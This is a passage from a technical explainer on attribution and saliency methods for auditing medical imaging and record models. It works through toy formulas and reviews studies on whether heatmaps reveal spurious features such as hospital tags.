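where π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original and the penalty keeps the formula simple. The weights b1, b2 and so on are the attributions. Without a penalty, and with equal weight on all four combinations of lesion and mark, they are 0.25 and 0.55. If each deletion cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, they become 0.28 and 0.58. So the user's definition of "near this patient" affects the answer.

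Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose late layers consist of maps showing where in the image each learned pattern appears. Let A_k be one of these maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over all cells of the map to get a weight a_k, then adds the maps together:

heat(cell) = max(0, Σ_k a_k × A_k(cell))

Suppose one map has a 1 at the lesion and another has a 1 in the corner with the mark. If the network sums each map to get L and M, the weights are the gradients, 0.3 and 0.6, and the heatmap shows 0.3 at the lesion and 0.6 in the corner. In a common design, the maps for a 224 × 224 pixel scan are only 7 × 7 cells, so a small mark and the tissue beside it can fall in the same cell.

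Attention weights are available at no extra cost in transformers, the usual networks for notes and coded records. At each step, the network calculates a score s_j for every token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

An attention layer multiplies each token's value v_j by its weight and adds up the results. A token with a large weight can therefore have less effect than one with a small weight. Suppose the word "lesion" has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.25, while a hospital's name has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3. "Lesion" contributes 0.2 and the hospital's name contributes 0.6. A real transformer repeats this step many times, in parallel and in sequence, so any single set of weights is an even worse guide to the output.

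| Method | Question it answers | Runs of the network | Lesion, mark | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How sensitive is the risk to a slight change? | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.3, 0.6 | Continuous measurements, images |
| Occlusion | How far does the risk fall without this part? | 1 per part, plus 1 | 0.3, 0.6 | Images, short notes, tables |
| Integrated gradients | How does the difference from a reference build up along a straight line? | 20 to 300, with backward passes | 0.25, 0.55 | Images, notes |
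| Shapley values | What does the input add on average, over all orders? | 2ⁿ, or thousands of samples | 0.25, 0.55 | Tables |
| LIME | Which simple formula imitates the network near this patient? | Hundreds or more | 0.25 to 0.3, 0.55 to 0.6 | Notes, images split into regions |
| Grad-CAM | Which areas contain patterns that raise the risk? | 1, plus a partial backward pass | 0.3, 0.6 | Images |
| Attention weights | How much does one step draw on each token? | 1 | No fixed relation | Notes and records, as a first look only |

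For clinical notes, integrated gradients gives an attribution to each number in the list that represents a word, and the auditor adds these to get one attribution per word. Deleting words is easier to explain to a doctor, but deleting "no" from "no sign of pneumonia" reverses the meaning, so single words are often the wrong unit.

### The reference can hide the mark

The attribution to the mark depends on the choice of reference patient. If the reference patient has the mark but no lesion, the reference risk is 0.6 and only 0.3 is left to divide between the inputs. The mark is the same in both patients, so it gets 0 and the lesion gets 0.3. The network still relies on the mark for most of this patient's risk, but the attribution no longer shows it.

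This can easily happen in practice. If a hospital marks all its scans and an auditor draws the background cases from its archive, every attribution to the mark will be zero. A mixed background gives an attribution in between. If half the background scans have the mark and none shows a lesion, the lesion and the mark each get 0.275, which makes them look equally important.

For images, the usual reference is a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for object recognition, where the network's score for a black picture is close to zero. But integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the reference, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however the network uses it. A pneumothorax looks dark on an X-ray, so a black reference could hide the sign the network should use. For tabular data, a reference of all zeros is unrealistic because it includes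 a blood pressure of zero. Data from real patients without the suspected feature make a better reference, and it helps to try several.

### When the lesion and the mark always occur together

Now let the network use only the mark:

f = 0.1 + 0.8M

Suppose L and M are always equal in the data and half the patients have both. The average risk is 0.5. A patient with both has a risk of 0.9, which leaves 0.4 to divide between L and M.

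To calculate Shapley values, the software needs the risk when it knows the lesion but not the mark. It can fill in the mark in two ways:

- Marginal: v(S) is the average of f with the inputs in S fixed and the others drawn from the whole population.
- Conditional: v(S) is the average of f among patients who have these values for the inputs in S.

The marginal version fixes the lesion at 1 and draws the mark at random, ignoring the correlation between them. The average risk is still 0.5, so the lesion adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while the mark gets 0.4. The conditional version keeps the correlation, and because every patient with a lesion has the mark, knowing about the lesion raises the expected risk to 0.9. Whichever input comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.2 over the two orders.

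An auditor who wants to know which inputs the network relies on needs the marginal version. The conditional version shows which inputs carry information about the network's output. This is useful if, for example, a hospital plans to stop recording one input and wants to know how well the others could replace it. It is misleading as a test of reliance because it gives the lesion half the credit, although the network does not use the lesion. A second network with the formula 0.1 + 0.8L would get the same conditional values, 0.2 each, so the auditor could not tell a network that detects lesions from one that detects marks.

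The marginal version also has a drawback. It runs the network on patients with a lesion but no mark, a combination that never occurs in the data. The network was not trained on this combination, so its output may be erratic. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unfamiliar combinations could distort Shapley values.

Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable when developers retrain a network. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair of inputs). If one training run produces a model that relies more on the lesion and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the mark, any fixed order is wrong for one of them. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability.

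Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and to report a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a hospital runs one particular model, which may rely entirely on the mark even if the average is a tie. An auditor of a finished model should explain that model and use the retrained ones only to learn how much of the result was due to chance in training.

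### Why two correct calculations can disagree

Redundant inputs produce one of the sharpest disagreements between attribution methods. Suppose either the lesion or the mark is enough to raise the predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.9. When both are present, occlusion gives each a score of 0, because hiding one leaves the prediction at 0.9. Shapley values split the increase of 0.8 equally, giving each 0.4.

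Integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed in the first example, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, each with a reference value of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference values to the actual ones. Shapley values give each input half the credit because whichever input is changed from 0 second causes the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

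Shapley values can also average away an effect that is present in the real patient. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.3 with neither feature, 0.5 with the mark alone, 0.8 with the lesion alone and 0.6 with both. The mark raises the risk by 0.2 if there is no lesion and lowers it by 0.2 if there is one. For a patient with both, the mark's Shapley value is 0, but removing the mark from the scan would raise the predicted risk from 0.6 to 0.8.

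In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study features like this, which lower the score for the complete image but may raise it when the network sees only part of the image. In one experiment, they put a red marker on every dog picture and some of the cat pictures, so the marker could lower the "cat" score for a complete picture of a cat. They found that Shapley values and other common methods often gave such features more credit than the least core did. The least core is an alternative from game theory that limits how far the credit given to any group of inputs can fall below the score that group would achieve alone.

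When attribution methods disagree about a suspected feature, the feature usually either interacts with another input or duplicates it. An auditor can tell which by running the network on all four combinations of the two inputs, with each present or absent. The auditor should not average the methods' results or choose the most plausible heatmap.

### From one patient to the whole dataset

Auditors usually summarize an input's attributions across patients by averaging their absolute values, because positive and negative values can cancel in a simple average. In the example with f = 0.1 + 0.8M, the mark's marginal Shapley value is +0.4 in patients who have it and −0.4 in those who don't, so the simple average is 0, while the average absolute value is 0.4.

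Absolute averages can still hide a rare feature. In the first formula, if 90 patients have only a lesion and 10 have both a lesion and a mark, the average attribution measured from a patient with neither is 0.205 for the lesion and 0.055 for the mark. The lesion's average is much larger, although the mark dominates the prediction for one patient in ten. Averaging heatmaps has the opposite bias, because a corner mark is always in the same place and stands out in the average, while lesions appear in different places and blur together.

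Clustering keeps different kinds of prediction apart. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of images. Their heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and passes it back layer by layer:

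R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) × R_j

R_j is the share of the output assigned to unit j, and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit received contributions of 0.2 from one source and 0.6 from another, it passes back a quarter of its share to the first and three quarters to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues object that this method can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs, because the result depends on how each network is wired.

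SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps h to a common size and measures how similar each pair is, for instance with

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It keeps the links between close neighbours and puts the similarities in a matrix S. From this it calculates I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps fall into three completely separate groups, exactly three eigenvalues of this matrix are zero. In real data the groups overlap a little, so the auditor looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump. The matching eigenvectors place each heatmap in a space where ordinary clustering works. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added two-dimensional maps of this space for visual inspection.

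Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. It sorted an older image classifier's heatmaps for horses into four groups, two of which centred on a source tag that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. SpRAy also revealed a fault that a manual review of heatmaps had missed. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* applied the same steps to brain scans, reducing images and heatmaps to a resolution of 2 mm before clustering.

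Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy independently and got less encouraging results. They used it to sort images by a spurious feature they already knew about. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and the rarest combinations of label and feature had only ten. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures with a bright or dark background. On face photographs with a faint or bold watermark, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there.

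The medical results were mixed. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the spurious feature was the follicle's size, between 63% and 97% of the images in each group belonged there. On one set of breast cancer tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar covering part of a few images instead of the intended target, the colour difference between two hospitals. Finding the bar might have been useful in an audit. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the groups by hand on maps of the heatmaps. An auditor who does not know what to look for would have trouble choosing the right setting.

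### Comparing heatmaps with OSCAR

OSCAR, the method introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, starts with a feature that an auditor suspects a network relies on. For example, if a chest X-ray network relies on the patient's sex, the image areas that influence its predictions should resemble those that influence the predictions of a network trained to recognise sex.

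1. Take the audited network and train two more. One predicts the disease from balanced data, in which the disease is equally common in both sexes. The other predicts sex.
2. Produce a heatmap from each network for every test image.
3. Divide all images into the same regions and average the heatmap within each region.
4. Rank the regions in each image by importance, then take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking per network.
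5. Calculate how far the audited network's ranking agrees with the sex network's ranking, beyond what both share with the balanced network.
6. Map the regions that contribute most to the agreement.

Step 5 uses a partial correlation. With A for the audited network, S for the sex network and B for the balanced one, it is

ρ(A, S given B) = (ρ_AS − ρ_AB × ρ_SB) / √[(1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_SB²)]

If the audited ranking correlates 0.8 with the sex ranking and 0.5 with the balanced ranking, and the sex and balanced rankings correlate 0.4 with each other, the corrected correlation between the audited and sex rankings is 0.6/0.79, or about 0.76. The correction matters because any two chest X-ray networks will rely more on the chest than on the edges of the image.

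The researchers created a strong shortcut by selecting 10,000 chest X-rays in which 99.5% of the women and 0.5% of the men had fluid around the lung. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 for a brain MRI network trained mostly on healthy women and on men with Alzheimer's disease. As they added more X-rays of healthy women and of men with fluid, the correlation fell towards zero.

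They also trained a probe to predict sex from the internal activations in the first X-ray design. Its AUROC was 0.924 for the network with the shortcut and 0.909 for the balanced network. These values are too close for an auditor to have used the probe to tell which network had learned the shortcut, whereas OSCAR's correlation differed a great deal between the two.

The method needs a recorded attribute, enough patients to build a balanced training set, and aligned images. It compares only the locations two networks use, and they can use the same location for different reasons. Its significance test treats regions as independent when it shuffles them, but neighbouring regions of a coarse Grad-CAM heatmap have nearly the same values, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The experiments also used extreme imbalances, and nobody has established what level of correlation should worry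 an auditor when the link between sex and disease is as weak as it is in most hospitals.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

The limits described so far come from particular examples. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Here, a method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

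Suppose a model's only input is m, the brightness of a hospital's mark on a scan, from 0 for no mark to 1 for the brightest. The patient's scan has m = 0.8 and the reference scan has m = 0. Because m is the only input, completeness means its attribution must equal the difference in predicted risk between the two scans.

| Network | Risk at m = 0 | Risk at m = 0.8 | Risk from m = 0.7 to m = 0.9 | Attribution |
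|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays at 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | Stays at 0.5 | 0.4 |

Networks A and B have the same attribution, but only B reacts to a slightly brighter mark. A and C behave identically near the patient and have different attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the patient and any attribution, some network has both. It follows that for any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether a network is sensitive to an input near this patient,

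specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the share of insensitive networks that the rule identifies correctly, and sensitivity is the share of sensitive networks that it identifies correctly, both in the worst case. No rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which achieves 0.5 for each.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient and that at least part of the reference lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible networks is flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem does not apply to the lesion and mark formulas above, because their inputs take only two values.

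It also concerns small changes to the patient's input values. An auditor may care more about the effect of removing the mark, which the attribution of 0.4 correctly gives for network C. When several inputs interact, an attribution can fail to give this effect, as with the mark whose Shapley value was 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst case over all possible networks may not describe the networks people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard non-clinical datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then used attributions to guess which inputs the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test treated single pixels as features and changed them by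 up to 10% of their range, which is a much harder task than noticing that a heatmap highlights a mark in the corner of an image. Trials with whole marks and other planted features are a better test of whether heatmaps can reveal such marks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then testing the network directly. For a ten-pixel watermark and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to the watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms. That is fewer than the 50,000 runs SHAP could need for a single prediction.

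### What an auditor should write down

Another auditor should be able to repeat an attribution and get the same numbers, which requires a record of at least four choices.

**Choice of output.** Attributions for a probability differ from those for its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). In the first example, switching from probability to log-odds raises the lesion's share of the total from 31% to 36%. For a network that predicts several diseases or time periods, the record should also include which disease or period the attribution explains.

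The record should identify the reference image or background patients, and include the network's predicted risk for them and the number that have the suspected feature. If they all have it, the attribution cannot show that the network relies on it.

When inputs are correlated, an auditor using SHAP should say whether the software filled in missing inputs from the whole population or from similar patients. The auditor should also list inputs that nearly duplicate each other and report an attribution for the group as a whole. For a lesion and a mark that always occur together, the group's total is 0.4 with either way of filling in missing inputs, even though the individual shares differ.

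**The number of samples.** One random order of the inputs in the first example gives the mark either 0.5 or 0.6. Averaging over 25 random orders gives a standard error of 0.01. Record models such as Comet add a second source of noise because they estimate risk by counting simulated futures. If an auditor compares 60 futures simulated with an entry in a patient's record to 60 simulated without it, at a risk of about 0.20, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to reliably detect a real effect of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 3,200 futures for each version of the record.

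## Whether attributions reveal a spurious feature nobody suspected

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's mark can check the attribution at the mark. Often nobody suspects a particular feature, and the auditor hopes that a heatmap will reveal one. This can work, as when SpRAy exposed the blue padding around the aeroplane photographs. But we cannot estimate from such successes how often heatmaps miss a spurious feature, because nobody reports the features that stay hidden.

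To measure how often explanations miss a spurious feature, researchers plant one. They add an artifact, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, then train one network on the altered dataset and another on the original. They compare the two networks' explanations to see whether they differ in a way that would alert someone to the artifact.

The test is valid only if the first network really relies on the artifact and the clean one does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check this with a spurious score. For an artifact that goes with class j,

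score = P(prediction is j after adding the artifact | prediction was not j before)

If a network assigns 150 X-rays to other classes, and pasting in the tag moves 135 of them to class j, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every artifact and class. The score tests reliance on an artifact more directly than any heatmap does, but the tester must know which artifact to add.

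### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), had an encouraging result. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network predicted the matching animal for 97% of sky and bamboo pictures with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds.

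They compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that assigned all attribution to the background. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal map, which weighted the background by the attribution it received when shown without an animal, so the heatmaps did highlight the background.

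People underused this evidence. In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated whether to sell a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image) and 3 with integrated gradients. For a sound classifier, the medians were 4, 4 and 3, respectively. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended selling the classifier.

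### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

The 2022 study used medical images, with artifacts that are easier to overlook. One task was to assign hand X-rays to five age groups, from infancy to after puberty, using 12,282 training images. Another was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4, using 5,778 training images. A third used photographs of dogs. The artifacts were a small "MGH" hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the artifact always went with the pre-puberty group.

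The researchers tested four attribution methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the layers. They again used SSIM to compare the heatmaps, this time in three ways. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table below covers the hand X-rays. Each cell gives the range for the first three methods, then the value for guided backpropagation.

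| Heatmaps compared | Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on images with the artifact, against an ideal map of the artifact | Known signal detection (K-SSD) | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Spurious and clean networks on images without the artifact | Cause for concern (CCM) | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| Spurious and clean networks on images with the artifact | False alarm (FAM) | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

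A high K-SSD is good, but high values of the other two measures are bad because an auditor would then see much the same heatmap whether or not the network relied on the artifact.

When the auditor knows about the tag, attributions can confirm that the network relies on it. The auditor has to choose images that carry the tag and compute attributions for the class associated with it, since a heatmap for "late puberty" may not show what drives "pre-puberty". Even under these conditions, no method revealed that a network relied on the blur. A blur has no edges and covers most of the picture, so even a correct heatmap would be hard to read.

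Heatmaps can't highlight the tag if the auditor looks only at images without it, but they can still differ from a clean network's heatmaps. CCM measures how similar the two networks' heatmaps are. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The score of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this well. The other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. The paper's tables don't include the similarity between two clean networks trained from different starting points, so we can't tell whether the tag caused the difference. An auditor with only one network would also have nothing to compare it with.

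The false alarms are the most troubling result for anyone who already relies on heatmaps. The researchers also compared the clean network's heatmaps with the ideal map of the tag, which they should not resemble at all. On knees, SmoothGrad scored 0.48 for the clean network and 0.49 for the spurious one. On dogs, plain gradients scored higher for the clean network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Some of this similarity may be due to a weakness of SSIM, whose score also rises when two maps are blank in the same places. But a tag has sharp, bright edges, and a gradient can be large at such edges even if the tag does not change the prediction.

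### Explanations that are not heatmaps

The same study tested two other kinds of explanation. One is concept activation, in a version called TCAV, which starts with a set of images that share something the auditor can name, such as a visible wrist joint. Software finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from others, then measures how the score for a class changes along that direction. As concepts, the researchers used the artifacts and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge age, with 325 images for each part.

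When the researchers tested TCAV on the spurious concepts, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed the blur, and it raised no false alarm on the clean network. When they tested only the six anatomical concepts, the rankings for the spurious and clean networks did not differ significantly, so an auditor who had not thought to test for a tag would have seen nothing wrong. Another method splits images into segments and proposes its own concepts, so auditors don't have to think of them, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images the researchers tried and failed on stripes and blur.

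Training point ranking lists the training images that most affect the network's error on a given test image. When the test image had a tag and the network was spurious, more of the top-ranked images had tags, which helps someone who is looking for tags. But the network's reliance on tags also improved the rankings' score on a common quality measure, the share of top images that belong to the correct class, because every tagged training image was in the pre-puberty class.

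In a second user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned half the groups about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, participants gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among those warned, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV. The explanations seem to have made people a little more doubtful, though those who saw training point ranking also gave the sound classifier a median of 3.

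### Heatmaps that ignore the network

Some false alarms arise because the heatmap depends more on the image than on the network. A randomisation test can detect this. The auditor replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, produces the heatmap again, and continues layer by layer towards the input. The randomised network can no longer classify images, so its heatmaps should change. If they stay the same, they don't depend on what those layers had learned.

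Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on VGG-16, a standard image network. Guided backpropagation and several related methods, including one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the upper layers were randomised as before. This probably explains why guided backpropagation, which highlights a tag because the tag has edges, scored highest in the 2022 study both for finding the tag and for false alarms.

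Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two chest X-ray networks at one American hospital and checked 303,768 decisions per network there and at sites in California and Vietnam. Their Grad-CAM heatmaps passed easily, since the average correlation between the maps before and after randomising the final layer was near zero (0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other).

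The researchers then asked whether a plausible heatmap goes with a correct prediction. They measured plausibility as

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image the chest covers)

A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. E separated the convolutional network's correctly reported findings from its wrongly reported ones with an AUROC of 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 in California and 0.62 in Vietnam. The network's confidence did better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69. An error detector that combined confidence with E got worse in Vietnam, because findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Vietnam.

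This study undermines the practice of treating a heatmap inside the lungs as a sign that a prediction is sound. It planted no spurious feature, so it does not measure how well heatmaps reveal a particular one.

### Two replies

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the way the 2022 study measured explanations. They built an ideal explainer that always highlights the right thing and a useless one that outputs random noise. On simple drawings of hearts and ovals, the ideal heatmaps had a K-SSD of 1.000 and the random ones 0.965. CCM and FAM also barely separated the two explainers.

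The measures therefore need a baseline from random heatmaps in every new setting. This weakens the X-ray results less than it may seem, because Adebayo and colleagues did check random images and found an SSIM below 0.001.

As a replacement, Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a classifier to read the explanations:

1. Train 100 networks with the artifact and 100 without it.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind each explanation came from.
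3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS), and 0.5 means that it found no usable information.

The ideal heatmaps scored 0.82 and the random ones 0.51. Using many networks of each kind also addresses the missing baseline in CCM, because the classifier has to find differences that persist across training runs.

When the researchers applied EDS to real methods, including integrated gradients, they found that explanations often contain substantial information about whether a network relies on an artifact, frequently in a form that people cannot see. Even the explanation of an image without the artifact could plausibly contain this information. In the formula used earlier, f = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.5M + 0.1LM, the gradient for the mark is 0.5 in a patient who has neither lesion nor mark, because the network would react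 if a mark appeared in the empty corner. In a real heatmap, this would be a faint pattern among thousands of noisy pixels.

EDS measures the information in the explanations, but it does not give an auditor a working detector. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or clean for one artifact. An auditor with a single finished network and an unsuspected artifact has no such examples. The networks also classified simple artificial shapes, and explanations for networks that read X-rays may not contain the same amount of information.

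The other reply concerns the choice of method. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. They tested five methods on an ordinary network, as well as Attri-Net, a network built to be interpretable. Attri-Net draws a map for each disease and uses a logistic regression to predict the disease from that map, so the map is part of the calculation.

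Their main measure was confounder sensitivity:

CS = (artifact pixels among the 10% with the highest attribution) / (all artifact pixels)

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10% of the heatmap's values, CS is 0.75. A random heatmap would score about 0.10. The researchers used only images where adding the artifact changed the prediction, so they knew the network relied on it. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when the prediction did.

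SHAP and Attri-Net performed best, with Attri-Net the more consistent. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but had trouble with the vertical lines. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation performed poorly. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training data had contained the artifact, the same fault Adebayo and colleagues had found. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify this kind of faulty behaviour.

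### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Sun and colleagues knew what the artifact was, where it was and which predictions it had changed. Their good results for SHAP should therefore be compared with the K-SSD results for the tag, and they provide little evidence about whether an auditor who didn't suspect an artifact would notice one.

| Study | Who or what judges the explanation | Does the judge know the artifact? | Result |
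|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Comparison with an ideal map | Yes | Most methods find the background |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Comparison of maps, and 200 people | Both versions | Visible artifacts found only if known |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Trained classifier | It learns from labelled examples | Information often present |
| Sun and colleagues | Comparison with the artifact's location | Yes | SHAP and Attri-Net work, gradient-based methods do poorly |

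The artifact's size and shape also affect whether attributions reveal it. The version of SHAP that Sun and colleagues used hides whole patches of the image. Hiding one patch can remove an entire tag, but a long thin line crosses many patches, so hiding any one of them leaves most of the line in place, which is the redundancy problem again. Success with a planted tag is therefore poor evidence that a method would find differences in image compression, which can affect every pixel.

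### Larger models

All the networks above are small image classifiers. Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. They are harder to test because they can sometimes answer without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that text-only models were about as accurate as some models that also received the X-ray.

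*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by first establishing what each model relied on. The researchers asked six open models whether an X-ray showed a given finding and kept the questions a model answered correctly. They then used an image editor to remove the finding from the area experts had marked, and kept only the cases where the answer changed. They also edited the rest of the image and dropped any case where that changed the answer. This left 3,940 cases in which the marked area was known to drive the answer.

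None of 11 existing attribution methods reliably found that area. The researchers drew a box around the highlighted pixels and measured its overlap with the experts' box (the shared area divided by the combined area). When the models answered directly, the best existing method on each of three datasets reached 39%, 14% and 23%. Even these figures overstate how well the gradient-based method, which scored best on two of the datasets, located the marked area. It captured all or nearly all of that area, but its box must have covered most of the picture.

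The researchers' own method, MedFocus, reached 54%, 15% and 33%. It occludes one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, and reports the region with the largest effect. It can report only regions on its list, so it could not identify a hospital's mark in the corner. If no region has a large enough effect, it returns the whole image, which an auditor could take as a reason to look outside the anatomy.

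The models used the right evidence in these cases, so the study does not measure how often the methods would find a spurious feature. A bright tag may be easier to find than a faint shadow in a lung. Still, if a method often misses medically sensible evidence that a model used, its failure to show a spurious feature gives little reassurance. The models had 3 to 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, whose internal values outside auditors usually cannot obtain.

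Attention maps look even weaker. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that 3.7% of the attention in MedGemma, Google's open medical model, fell inside the box around a finding, less than in boxes of the same kind placed elsewhere on the image (4.2% to 5.2%). On another set of X-rays, no method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's heatmap inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Ordinary chest X-ray classifiers did clearly better than chance on the same test, so the test was not impossible.

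The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, rejects this way of scoring, arguing that a model can attend to the correct region without tracing the exact outline of a lesion. By the report's looser measure, the model attended to the relevant region in 90.2% of chest X-rays and 78.7% of bone and joint images. The objection is fair, but a model can also satisfy a looser measure more easily without using the patient's image.

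### Comparing heatmaps with an average patient

An audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, accepted at the MICCAI 2026 conference on medical imaging, tested whether attributions reveal a spurious feature nobody suspected. The researchers compared heatmaps from four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and an extra sample of patients with pneumothorax, as iXBT's *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) describes.

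They also compared them with anatomical templates, which show where a disease appears on average. Fluid around the lung, for example, usually collects at the bottom of the chest, so a template that highlights that area in every patient would overlap well with most radiologists' markings, even though it contains no information about the individual patient.

On typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates. The evidence that MAIRA-2's and MedGemma's heatmaps followed the individual image came only from atypical cases, where the finding was far from its usual place. There was no such evidence for the two LLaVA models. An auditor who wants to know whether a heatmap depends on the patient should therefore look at patients whose disease is in an unusual place, who are easy to miss in an average over the whole test set.

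The researchers also withheld the diagnosis from the models, and the heatmaps then matched the radiologists' markings less well. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. That fits the template result, but it isn't the only explanation, because a person would also find a pneumothorax more easily after being told to look for one.

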